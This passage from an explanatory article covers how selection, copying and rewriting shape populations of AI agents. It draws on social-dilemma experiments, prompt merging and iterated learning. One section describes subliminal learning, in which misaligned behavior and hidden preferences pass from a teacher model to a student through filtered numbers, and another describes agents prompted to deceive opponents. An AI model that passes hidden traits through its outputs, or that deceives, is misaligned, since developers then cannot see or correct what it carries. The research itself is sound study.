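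The second row is a problem for Price's method. Being fast helps only the agent itself, but the method attributes 36% of the change to selection between groups because one group has more fast agents. Sober and Wilson discuss a similar case with herds of fast and slow zebras. They reply that a herd is not a group with respect to running speed if one zebra's speed does not affect another's fitness. This answers the objection, but using the equation then requires first knowing who affects whom. Contextual analysis estimates those effects.

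The third row is a problem for contextual analysis. Both groups end up the same size, so neither has outcompeted the other, but the method still finds a group effect of +0.028. Agents in the more cooperative group get more help but face stronger competition for its ten places. Sober and Wilson note that contextual analysis can even find group selection when there is only one group. For a developer, contextual analysis is better for estimating how teammates affect an agent's number of copies, while Price's method shows whether more productive teams have taken a larger share of the population.

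### Groups that are copied whole

So far, "group selection" has meant that an agent's group affects how many copies the agent leaves. The term can also mean that whole groups leave copies. Biologists call these multilevel selection 1 and 2, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same events. The two groups of ten grew to 22 and 13 agents. Under the first meaning, which counts agents, cooperation rose from 50% to 53.1%. Under the second, which counts groups, each group left exactly one successor, and the average share of cooperators in a group fell from 50% to 45.1%.

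Selection of the second kind happens only when a system copies whole teams. Suppose it duplicates the team with eight cooperators and deletes the other. Cooperation then rises from 50% to 80% in one step. A free rider in the copied team gets one copy in each new team, as a cooperator does, so it gains nothing from free riding. Copying whole teams can also preserve traits that no single agent has, such as an arrangement in which one agent writes code and another reviews it.

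But the two free riders also get copied. If every team now has the same eight cooperators and two free riders, selection between teams has no further effect until some of the teams change. Dividing a hundred agents into teams of ten also gives the system only ten teams to choose from, so a lucky score matters more. And if the system copies agents by individual score inside each team between rounds of team copying, free riders regain their advantage. At the payoffs in the example, one such round would reduce a team's share of cooperators from 80% to 76.4%.

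## What happens when populations of AI agents evolve in social dilemmas?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group gains by holding back, but everyone does worse if they all do. The two groups of ten faced such a dilemma, with two fixed types of agent. In experiments, a neural network or language model produces the behavior and may respond to its partners in ways nobody specified. Researchers have studied selection in these dilemmas among robots, learning agents and language models. The results depend heavily on group size and on which agents the copying rule compares.

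### Robots and evolved motives

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, evolved teams of simulated foraging robots. The robots in a team were either identical or different, and selection acted on either single robots or whole teams. Which of the four combinations worked best depended on how much cooperation the task required.

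The same researchers tested Hamilton's rule in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011). Simulated robots in groups of eight collected food items, and a robot that brought one in could keep the reward or share it with the other seven. The researchers set the cost and benefit of sharing and the relatedness within groups, then let populations evolve for hundreds of generations. Sharing became common when relatedness was greater than the cost divided by the benefit, as the rule predicts. The prediction held even though a small neural network controlled each robot, so one mutation could change several behaviors at once. However, the rewards added together, and even the simplest version of the rule works in that case.

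In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) combined evolution with learning. Groups of five agents used reinforcement learning to learn two games. In one, somebody had to clean a river for apples to grow. In the other, apples grew back only if the players left some unpicked. Each agent also received an internal reward, which a small evolving neural network calculated from the whole group's rewards.

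Cooperation did not develop when selection used each agent's own score in randomly formed groups. It did develop when all members of a group shared one reward network and selection chose among these networks by the group's total score. Selection could still use individual scores for the rest of each agent. A designer may therefore not need to select every part of an agent by the group's score, as long as the part that determines its motives is selected that way.

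### Passing on prompts and advice

In these experiments, new robots and agents inherited something from the old ones. Experiments with language models vary more. In some, new agents receive text that earlier agents used or wrote. In others, researchers measure payoffs in real games and calculate which model would spread, without copying any agents.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied agents that actually passed advice from one generation to the next. Twelve agents played the donor game, in which one agent decides how much of its resources to give to another, which receives twice that amount. Donors had some information about how their partners had treated others, so a good reputation could benefit an agent. After twelve rounds, the best six agents survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, over ten generations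 cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

These changes may not all come from selection. Claude might write more generous strategies whenever it revises old ones, regardless of which agents survive. In the Price equation, that increase would belong to the transmission term. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their design could not rule this out. The effect could be large, since accuracy in the arithmetic market rose even when the program chose parents at random. Running the donor game with randomly chosen survivors would help separate the two causes.

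*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* also copied actual text, over a much longer period. Fifty GPT-4o agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting in any single round, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which spread and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation lasted in all three languages and in every network that determined who played whom, but its stability depended heavily on the network. A network can help cooperators if copies stay close to their parents, because cooperators then play one another more often than they would by chance.

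### Hundreds of simulated users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. In half of the prompts they requested a "Collective" strategy that put the group first, and in the other half a "Selfish" one. The models described each strategy in words, then turned it into code. There were 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

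Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round:

- **Public goods.** Each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double, and all players share the result equally.
- **Collective risk.** Each player again keeps or contributes one unit. Everyone receives two more units if at least half of the group contributes.
- **Common pool.** Players harvest a stock that regrows, taking either a restrained amount or twice as much. If everyone takes the larger amount in the same round, the stock disappears for good.

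The evolving population consisted of 512 simulated users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, users played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with one random other user and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had earned the same and rose to 73% for the largest possible difference. Occasionally a user's model or attitude changed at random. These are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs per condition:

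| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

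Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest. In the collective-risk game with 64 players, welfare would be about 23% if nobody ever contributed.

Without selection, random changes would keep Collective users at about 50% on average. They made up 40% in the small public goods groups, so selection still worked against them, though much less than in large groups.

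### Why small groups helped

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in two of the games to group selection, because groups of four more often consist entirely of Collective users.

This explanation is incomplete for the public goods game. In a group of four, each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the contributor, and random grouping doesn't make contributors more likely to meet one another, so players who always contributed would lose out. But many Collective strategies were conditional, so this reasoning doesn't directly apply to them.

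One conditional strategy is to contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else contributed in the previous round. Gemini's Collective strategies were close to this one in tests with groups of four. Four players who use it earn 40 units each over 20 rounds. A player who never contributes earns only 21.5 units in a group with three of them, because they stop contributing after the first round. If the other three players don't all use the conditional strategy, it earns half a unit less than never contributing. It therefore does better on average than never contributing once about 30% of the population uses it.

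In groups of 64, the same strategy would need to make up about 95% of the population, because a single free rider among the other 63 ends the cooperation. Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies were more forgiving. In groups of four, they typically contributed if at least one other player had, which makes cooperation less fragile but easier to exploit.

In the common-pool game, a greedy player also gains less in a small group. Suppose one player always takes the larger amount and the others hold back. In a group of four, the stock falls to less than half its original size, and after 20 rounds the greedy player has only about 15% more than if it had held back too. Each of its partners has lost about 42%. In a group of 64, the stock hardly shrinks, and the greedy player gets about 97% more.

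The 91% welfare in small common-pool groups owed more to Gemini's strategies than to the Collective attitude. Gemini users made up 84% of the population, and almost half of them were Selfish. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies kept the stock healthy whatever the mix of attitudes, so selection favored a model whose "selfish" strategies did little harm. Gemini's strategies failed in larger groups. With 64 players, even a group using only its Collective strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare.

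In the collective-risk game, Collective users still lost out to Selfish users in small groups, because the most cooperative groups did not earn the most. If two of four players contribute, the group earns 10 units in a round, with 2 going to each contributor and 3 to each of the others. If all four contribute, it earns only 8. Collective strategies contributed too often, so a Selfish user could usually free-ride without pushing the group below the threshold. Total earnings were still much better than in large groups, partly because Selfish strategies sometimes contributed too.

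In this simulation, a user who copies a successful peer gets the same model and attitude but draws a new strategy at random from the 512 of that type. An unusually good strategy therefore doesn't pass to the copy, and no strategy outside the original collection can appear, so selection acts on differences between the six types' average results. Willis and colleagues intend this to model people who tell each other which assistant they use and how well it does, but not what its code contains. The percentages depend on how strongly payoffs affect copying, though larger groups did worse in every version they tried.

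*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated selection among strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The result was more hopeful, as a bias toward cooperation survived in populations of 12. The paper does not establish how much of the contrast with larger simulations is due to the selection rule or the population size. The game may also matter, because in a two-player game a player can punish the partner that defected, whereas in a group of 64, refusing to contribute hurts everyone.

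### One table or many

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, varied the population size and kept groups at six, whereas Willis and colleagues had varied the group size in a population of 512. The 2026 study used a different collective-risk game, in which each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes at least 120 units in total, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all of it with probability p, called the risk. A player who contributes 2 units every round gives an equal share of the target.

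The players were five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini almost always contributed exactly its share, while Grok contributed far more. Qwen usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so six copies of Qwen playing together almost never reached the target.

The researchers measured what each model earned alongside different numbers of each other model, then used those payoffs to calculate which models would last if lower earners tended to imitate higher earners. No agents copied each other in the study itself. In a population of six, which is a single table, selection favored Qwen most. At a risk of 0.9, groups of the selected models would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed tables, selection favored Gemini at moderate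 and high risk.

Everyone at a table faces the same catastrophe, so an agent that contributed less keeps more if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Unless the catastrophe is certain, that agent always has a higher expected payoff than tablemates who contributed more, even if its decision ruined the whole table.

For example, suppose the risk is 0.9 and everyone contributes a full share of 20 units, except one player who skips the last payment. The six players contribute 118 units in total and miss the target. The skipper has 22 units left and a 10% chance of keeping them, so its expected payoff is 2.2. The other five each have 20 units left and an expected payoff of 2.0. If the skipper had paid, all six would have kept 20.

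Skipping costs the skipper 17.8 units and costs its tablemates 90 in total. Whether it spreads depends on how many other agents share that second loss:

| Agents in the population | Skipper's loss | Average loss to each other agent | Skipper's relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.8 | 18.0 | +0.2 |
| 7 | 17.8 | 15.0 | −2.8 |
| 30 | 17.8 | 3.1 | −14.7 |

With six agents, the rule compares the skipper only with the agents it harmed, whereas with 30, most of the others sat at different tables and kept their 20 units. In Hamilton's rule, relatedness at a single table is negative because an agent is never its own partner, so it meets slightly fewer of its own type than agents of other types do. Selection can then favor an agent that harms itself if it harms the others more.

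The example simplifies the real games, where tables with five Gemini players and one Qwen player still reached the target in 11 of 30 cases, but it fits the calculated results well. Huynh and colleagues found that the advantage switched from Qwen to Gemini with only seven or eight agents. At low risk, both population sizes favored Qwen. In the example, at a risk of 0.1, an agent that skips the last payment loses only 0.2 units, less than the other 29 agents lose on average in a population of 30.

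Changing the population size affects how agents are compared, but also which tables can form and how easily a newcomer can take over. The winner could also change when selection was weak or the researchers left out one of the models. A developer who ranks the members of one team against each other should still expect the same danger. Comparing agents across many teams at least lets the ranking reflect the damage when an agent ruins its team.

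### Habits that happen to pay

Gemini contributed the same amount at almost every level of risk, so its success in larger populations does not mean that it had good judgment. Selection favored this fixed habit in the conditions where it worked. When the risk is below 0.5, a group earns most on average if nobody contributes. At a risk of zero, every contribution is wasted, but four of the five models still contributed.

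Several models correctly identified the choice with the higher expected payoff as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed. Removing words such as "must" and "disaster" from the prompt made little difference to most models at zero risk. Telling the models that only their own final cash mattered reduced Claude's average contribution at zero risk from 20.9 to 0.3 units, and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. At higher risks, both still contributed about 20. A trait that looks stable during selection may therefore depend on an instruction that a later prompt changes.

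An agent's earnings can differ greatly from its contribution, as Grok's did. Grok kept paying after its table had reached the target, and every other model earned more than Grok when they shared a table. But one Grok player was enough to help five Qwen players succeed in most games. That player's contribution was large, because the table would usually have failed without it. A system that scored agents by their own earnings would delete Grok and keep the agents that Grok had helped.

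The obvious remedy is to select groups. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment that tested this, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026). Prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. Here the prompts themselves changed over the generations, as they do in many systems that breed agents. The same contrast appeared between hens selected individually and hens selected by the cage.

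### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike hens, software agents can show a partner exactly how they will behave. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. This lets a program cooperate only with partners that will cooperate in return.

A simple program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs, two copies earn 3 points each. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the codes no longer match, both defect, and each earns 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, which game theorists call a program equilibrium. Such a program could do well even in a randomly mixed population, since it never cooperates with a defector. But a small rewrite, such as a new variable name, would make two equally cooperative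 programs defect against each other.

Language models can write more flexible programs if they understand the code they read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, 2025) gave models 239 human-written strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when all the names in the code were meaningless. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict.

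Agents built on Kimi-K2 then played repeated matches, writing a new program for each match after reading the opponent's previous one. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The agents told to use deception tried to exploit others most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive or exploit anyone relied heavily on countermeasures, so their cooperation was not simply based on trust.

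An agent that rewrites its own program between matches is learning rather than reproducing, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also studied how a population with all three kinds of instructions evolves. They found that it converged to approximate program equilibria, which need not be cooperative. If every program always defects without reading its opponent's code, no single agent can gain by changing its program, and open code doesn't help the first cooperator.

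## What changes between parent and child?

In the donor game, Claude may have written more generous strategies regardless of which agents survived. Biologists use the term transmission bias when children differ from their parents in a consistent direction, as they would here. The source of the bias depends on what a child inherits.

An exact copy of an agent's weights or code has no such bias, because parent and child share every trait that the files determine. The copy can still behave differently if the system gives it other tools, a new prompt or an empty memory. Many systems instead pass on text that a language model has rewritten or summarized, or train the child on the parent's outputs, and each method changes agents differently.

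### A language model as a source of mutations

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row, keeping every valid result. They did not score the programs, so any trend had to come from the rewriting. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction on three starting programs. For comparison, they ran a traditional method that replaces a random branch of the program with another random branch.

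The traditional method produced about 270 different programs per chain, with 143 different structures. (Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details such as "left" or "right".) The median language-model chain had only about 10 structures. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

The wording of the instruction had a large effect that was hard to predict. With "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced 140 structures on average, about as many as random mutation. With "Generate a program with a small mutation applied", it produced 1.7. Results also varied between models. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 contained six programs with a single structure, while one from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning contained 225 structures, though the researchers ran each model only once per instruction. They also didn't test what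 the programs did, so the structures the models favored could be good ones, but a population with so few structures would give selection little variation to act on.

### Why repeated copying returns to the same habits

A result about the evolution of human languages helps explain this. In iterated learning, each learner sees only the examples the previous learner produced, guesses the rule behind them, and produces examples for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that such a chain converges to the learners' prior, the probabilities they give each rule before seeing any examples.

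Suppose an agent either writes out its working or doesn't. To make a child, a language model reads one transcript of the parent's work. A transcript matches the parent's habit 90% of the time. The model's prior probability that an agent writes out its working is 80%.

1. If the transcript shows working, Bayes' rule raises the 80% to (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or 97%.
2. If it shows none, the same rule gives (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31%.
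3. The model gives the child the habit with that probability. A parent that writes out its working therefore has a child without the habit 9.4% of the time, and a parent that doesn't has a child with the habit 37.4% of the time.
4. The share of agents with the habit stops changing when gains equal losses, at 0.374 / (0.374 + 0.094) = 80%, which is the prior.

If no agent has the habit at first, the share rises to 37%, 57% and 68% in the first three generations and is close to 80% by the tenth. If every agent starts with it, the share falls to 80%. Both cases approach the same level because the prior affects every copy, while the founders' behavior directly affects only the first generation of copies.

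The outcome is different if the model always chooses the more probable habit. One transcript that is 90% reliable outweighs the prior, so both habits pass on equally well and the share settles at 50%. If the transcript is only 75% reliable, the prior always outweighs it and all the children write out their working. Griffiths and Kalish also assume that every learner has the same prior and that no habit is copied perfectly, because a chain that reached a perfectly copied habit would never leave it.

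Chains of language models show a similar pattern, although the models are not exact Bayesian learners. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites and compared the final texts with the originals. Properties such as toxicity tended toward the same level whatever the starting text. This convergence was stronger when the instruction was open-ended, such as to continue a text, than when it was to rephrase one without changing its meaning. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that repeated translation distorted information more in longer chains, and that the amount of distortion depended on the intermediate languages. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the theorem in reverse, running chains to infer a model's priors.

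### Summarized memories

Some systems replace an agent's experience with a short note for its successor. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this in 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. The rules of each world fit into 300 characters, and agents given them almost always succeeded. In the main test, eight agents in turn made one attempt each. Each agent then wrote a 300-character note for the next, based on its own attempt and the note it had received. The next agent saw only that note.

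All six models learned less this way than when one agent made all eight attempts and remembered everything. The eighth agent in a chain typically did about as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt. Liu then varied what the agents and the writers of the notes could see. These are the average scores of one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, out of a maximum of 5, for the last four attempts:

| What each new agent receives | Score |
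|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Everything, because it is the same agent throughout | 4.24 |

Changing the agent caused no loss, and most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. In the ten worlds where the model had lost most, access to the full record recovered 70% of the loss. Selecting those worlds for their large losses may exaggerate the benefit. Across all 56 worlds, the full record recovered 61%.

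From one note to the next, a correct fact survived 89% of the time, while a missing fact appeared only 14% of the time. At those rates, as in the last example, the share of facts in the notes should settle near 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%, but it leveled off at about 50%. Facts that take several attempts to work out were most at risk, because no writer had seen enough to recognize them and the raw observations were gone. Asking for evidence or a more structured note made little difference, but allowing 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83.

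### Successors trained on a parent's outputs

A child can also be a new model trained on text that its parent wrote. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, did this for ten generations with two 7-billion-parameter models. Every generation started from the same base model, so changes could build up only through the text. Rare variants disappeared before common ones, and regular word forms replaced irregular ones.

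The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score, where 1 is a perfect match, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who stopped after three generations might have concluded that the method was improving the language.

Guo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the training text: keeping everything, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% that a larger model rated as most coherent and informative. Only the third method sustained the consistent structure. Because the random filter discarded just as much text, the benefit must have come from the larger model's choice of passages.

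### Traits that the data do not show

Training on a parent's outputs can also pass on traits that nobody can see in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Give a model, the teacher, a trait, for instance by telling it that it loves owls.
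2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Remove any answer that is not just numbers in the right format.
4. Train a student, which starts as the same model without the trait, on the numbers that remain.
5. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

A control student gets the same training on numbers from a model without the trait. In the original study, students picked up animal preferences and misaligned behavior. Code and written reasoning could carry traits as well as numbers.

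The reproduction confirmed the effect but found it uneven. The most striking case was a preference for Donald Trump, whom the control student named in about 0.06% of its answers and the trained student in about 78%. Students named some animals, such as elephants, less often after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for them. One of the three models, Ministral, showed almost no effect. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the numbers of a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones.

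Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to teacher and student starting from the same weights, so that training the student to produce the teacher's numbers moves its weights in roughly the direction that gave the teacher its trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start matters a lot but is not strictly necessary. When small Pythia models taught copies of themselves, 97% of students showed more of the preference than any matching control, by a median of 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points.

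Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Blocking such a pattern may not stop the transfer. In one test in *A balloon effect* (2026), banning one channel reduced the transfer to 26% of its original size.

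Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. When they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size. It vanished when they trained all the model's weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights, so it can occur without LoRA. Nief and colleagues also showed that it depends on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. A developer who tests children under a different prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

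Breeding systems often start every child from the same base model, which makes this kind of inheritance more likely. If selection favors a parent with an unwanted trait, removing all visible signs of the trait from the parent's outputs may not stop the children from inheriting it.

### Merging two prompts

Chong, Ohsaki and Ng measured how much a child inherits when a system merges two prompts. In *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, agents that differ only in their system prompts negotiate over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. A merge combines the prompt of one agent, the recipient, with three sample replies from another, the donor. The system also requests a dose, the fraction of the donor's behavior that the child should take on. The researchers compared four methods:

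- In a free rewrite, a language model writes a completely new prompt.
- In a constrained rewrite, the model must keep the recipient's wording wherever it makes no replacement.
- In a tactic append, the model turns the donor's replies into short rules, which the system adds to the recipient's unchanged prompt.
- In a template append, the system adds the donor's replies themselves, without using a model.

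To see what children inherited, the researchers recorded how recipient, donor and child responded to eight scripted situations. They placed each child on a line where 0 means behaving like the recipient and 1 means behaving like the donor. As a control, they repeated each merge with a dose of zero. The figures are medians for 16 pairs of agents:

| Method | Position at zero dose | Further movement at a dose of 0.30 |
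|---|---|---|
| Free rewrite | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Constrained rewrite | 0 | +0.40 |
| Tactic append | 0 | +0.33 |
| Template append | 0 | +0.35 |

A free rewrite moved the child 30% of the way toward the donor even when the model was asked to take nothing from the donor. The child moved 39% of the way when the model couldn't see the donor's replies, so paraphrasing alone caused the movement. This is probably because the model's usual negotiating style lies between those of the more extreme founders. At a dose of 0.30, a free rewrite passed on 10% of the donor's behavior, a third of the amount requested, when measured from the zero-dose child. Measuring from the recipient would have made this seem like roughly 40%.

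A method passed the test if both rounds of measurement showed, with 95% confidence, that the movement was at least half the dose. Constrained rewrite and tactic append passed, free rewrite failed, and template append passed only in the first round. Three of the eight situations were the ones template append's pasted replies came from, so its children might have been repeating the donor's answers there, but they moved toward the donor in the other five too. Neither append method moved children further when the dose was larger. Tactic append moved them by the same 0.33 at a dose of 0.15.

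### Progress from removing weak agents

Chong and colleagues then used three of the methods in full evolutionary runs. Twelve agents competed for 40 generations, with two children added and two agents removed each time. Lower-ranked agents were more likely to be removed. To track progress, the researchers also tested the agents against a fixed panel of six founders, whose results did not affect selection. With N agents and k children per generation, the average panel score changes by

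(k / N) × (fidelity + operator bias + selection)

Fidelity is the average, over merges, of the fraction inherited times the donor's lead over the recipient in panel score. Operator bias is the average effect of the merging method itself, such as the effect of paraphrasing. Selection is the difference between the population's average score and the average score of the agents removed. If we count the recipient as the parent, fidelity and operator bias belong to the transmission term of the Price equation.

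The selection part can raise the average even if no child is better than its parent. Imagine four agents with scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80, averaging 65. Replacing the 50 with a copy of the 70 raises the average to 70, and replacing the 60 with a copy of the 80 raises it to 75. The average can keep rising until it reaches 80, but no agent is better than the best founder.

Chong and colleagues therefore counted a run as a success only if its final average beat the best founder, which scored 0.771:

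| Method | Average panel score, start and end | Average gain from recipient to child | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic append | 0.65 → 0.850 | +0.028 | 3 of 3 |
| Template append | 0.65 → 0.835 | +0.011 | 3 of 3 |
| Free rewrite | 0.66 → 0.738 | −0.001 | 0 of 3 |

Children made by free rewriting were no better than their recipients, so the rise in average score under that method came from removing weak agents. A chart of average scores would not show this, because all three methods would seem to work.

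The highest of twelve noisy scores is usually too high, so a single run tends to overestimate the best founder's score. With only six matches per founder, that score ranged from 0.737 to 0.880 across runs. Combining the results of nine runs gave 0.771, which may still be slightly too high, and that would make the test a little stricter.

The experiments used one model and one game, and did not include a full run with constrained rewriting. Many prompt-evolution systems also generate completely new prompts from their parents, so they may pass on just as little, but this study didn't test them. Appending has the drawback of producing more duplicates. By the end of each append run, between five and ten of the twelve agents were copies of another agent, compared with one to three under free rewriting.

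### When selection and loss balance

A useful trait can stay uncommon if copying often loses it. Suppose that agents with the trait leave 1 + s copies for every copy that other agents leave, and that a fraction u of those copies lose the trait. If a share p of the population has it now, the share in the next generation is

p(1 + s)(1 − u) / (1 + sp)

Setting this equal to p gives the share at which the trait settles:

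1 − u(1 + s) / s

With 10% more copies (s = 0.1) and a loss of 5% (u = 0.05), the trait settles at 1 − 0.55, or 45% of the population. In every generation, selection then adds 2.4 percentage points and copying removes the same amount. The trait disappears if the loss reaches s / (1 + s), which is about 9.1% here. With a loss of 10%, for example, the formula gives a negative number.

A trait can disappear too slowly for a short experiment to show the loss. A trait that starts in half the population and is lost in 10% of copies is still present in 18% of agents after 25 generations and in 4% after 100.

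Rewriting can also create a trait. If it adds the trait to 2% of copies whose parent lacks it, and still removes it from 10% of copies whose parent has it, the trait no longer disappears. It settles at 32% of agents if it gives the same advantage in copies, and at 17% if it gives no advantage.

### Runs without selection

More than half of this trait's rise from zero to 32% would have happened without selection, but a developer who saw the rise might credit selection with all of it. A neutral control, like the random-replacement runs of the arithmetic market, can reveal this by keeping the founders, tasks and rewriting method the same and removing only selection. Several neutral runs are necessary, because chance alone can make a trait common in a small population.

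Other controls isolate the effects of paraphrasing (a zero-dose merge) and of the training itself (a student trained on numbers from an ordinary model). Gurkan and colleagues recommend testing instructions by running chains of rewrites without selection, then choosing one that keeps producing new forms.

The effect of rewriting depends on which agents are rewritten, so subtracting the neutral result from the selected one does not give the exact contribution of selection. In the last example, rewriting raises the share of agents with the trait from zero to 17% in the neutral run. In the selected population, where the share is 32%, the same rewriting lowers it by about 2 points per generation. To separate the effects of selection and rewriting exactly, the system has to record every child's parent and measure the trait in both, which lets the developer calculate the two terms of the Price equation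 for each generation.

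## What does selection favor over many generations?

The Price equation describes one generation at a time. Over many generations, an agent's success also depends on how well its descendants do. The agent with the best score can end up with few descendants if rewriting often breaks its copies or if its line stops improving.

### Survival of the flattest

Suppose agent A has an intricate prompt and leaves three copies per generation, while agent B has a simpler prompt and leaves two. Rewriting a copy of A breaks it 60% of the time, and rewriting a copy of B breaks it 10% of the time. Broken copies leave no descendants, and the others are just like their parent. If the system rewrites every copy, A leaves 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 working copies and B leaves 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. After ten generations, B's line is about 58 times as large as A's. If the system rewrites only one copy in five, A leaves 2.64 working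 copies and B leaves 1.96, so A's line grows faster.

Biologists picture designs as points on a landscape whose height is fitness. A is on a high, narrow peak, where a small change lowers fitness sharply, and B is on a lower, broader one. If copies change often enough, selection favors B, an effect known as survival of the flattest.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested this in Avida. Claus Wilke, Christoph Adami and their colleagues started two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, they picked the 12 pairs in which the organism from the low-mutation population had the largest advantage in copying speed. That organism copied itself at least 1.5 times as fast as the other in every pair, and more than ten times as fast in two. They then had the two organisms in each pair compete at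 various mutation rates. In every pair, the faster organism won when mutations were rare and the slower one won when they were common.

*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) explains the result by multiplying an organism's copying speed by the share of its offspring that can survive, as in the example of A and B. It also reports that organisms became more robust even when their length was fixed, so they did not need to add useless code the way bloated programs do. They usually lost some copying speed as they became more robust.

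Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and confirmed that the winner switched, but the mutation rate at which it switched depended on the starting conditions. That rate averaged 1.4 mutations per copy in the original experiment, where each pair had the same starting conditions every time, and 2.0 when the starting conditions varied at random, though for one pair it fell from about 3.5 to 0.5. A developer could therefore expect the switch but would have trouble predicting the mutation rate at which it happens.

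Some evidence comes from other systems. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, the share of mutations that were lethal fell as the networks evolved. In 2003, Wilke and Adami knew of no clear demonstration in viruses, but a later theoretical paper cites *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* as confirming the prediction.

That theoretical paper is by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for a bell-shaped peak:

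long-run growth = peak height × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

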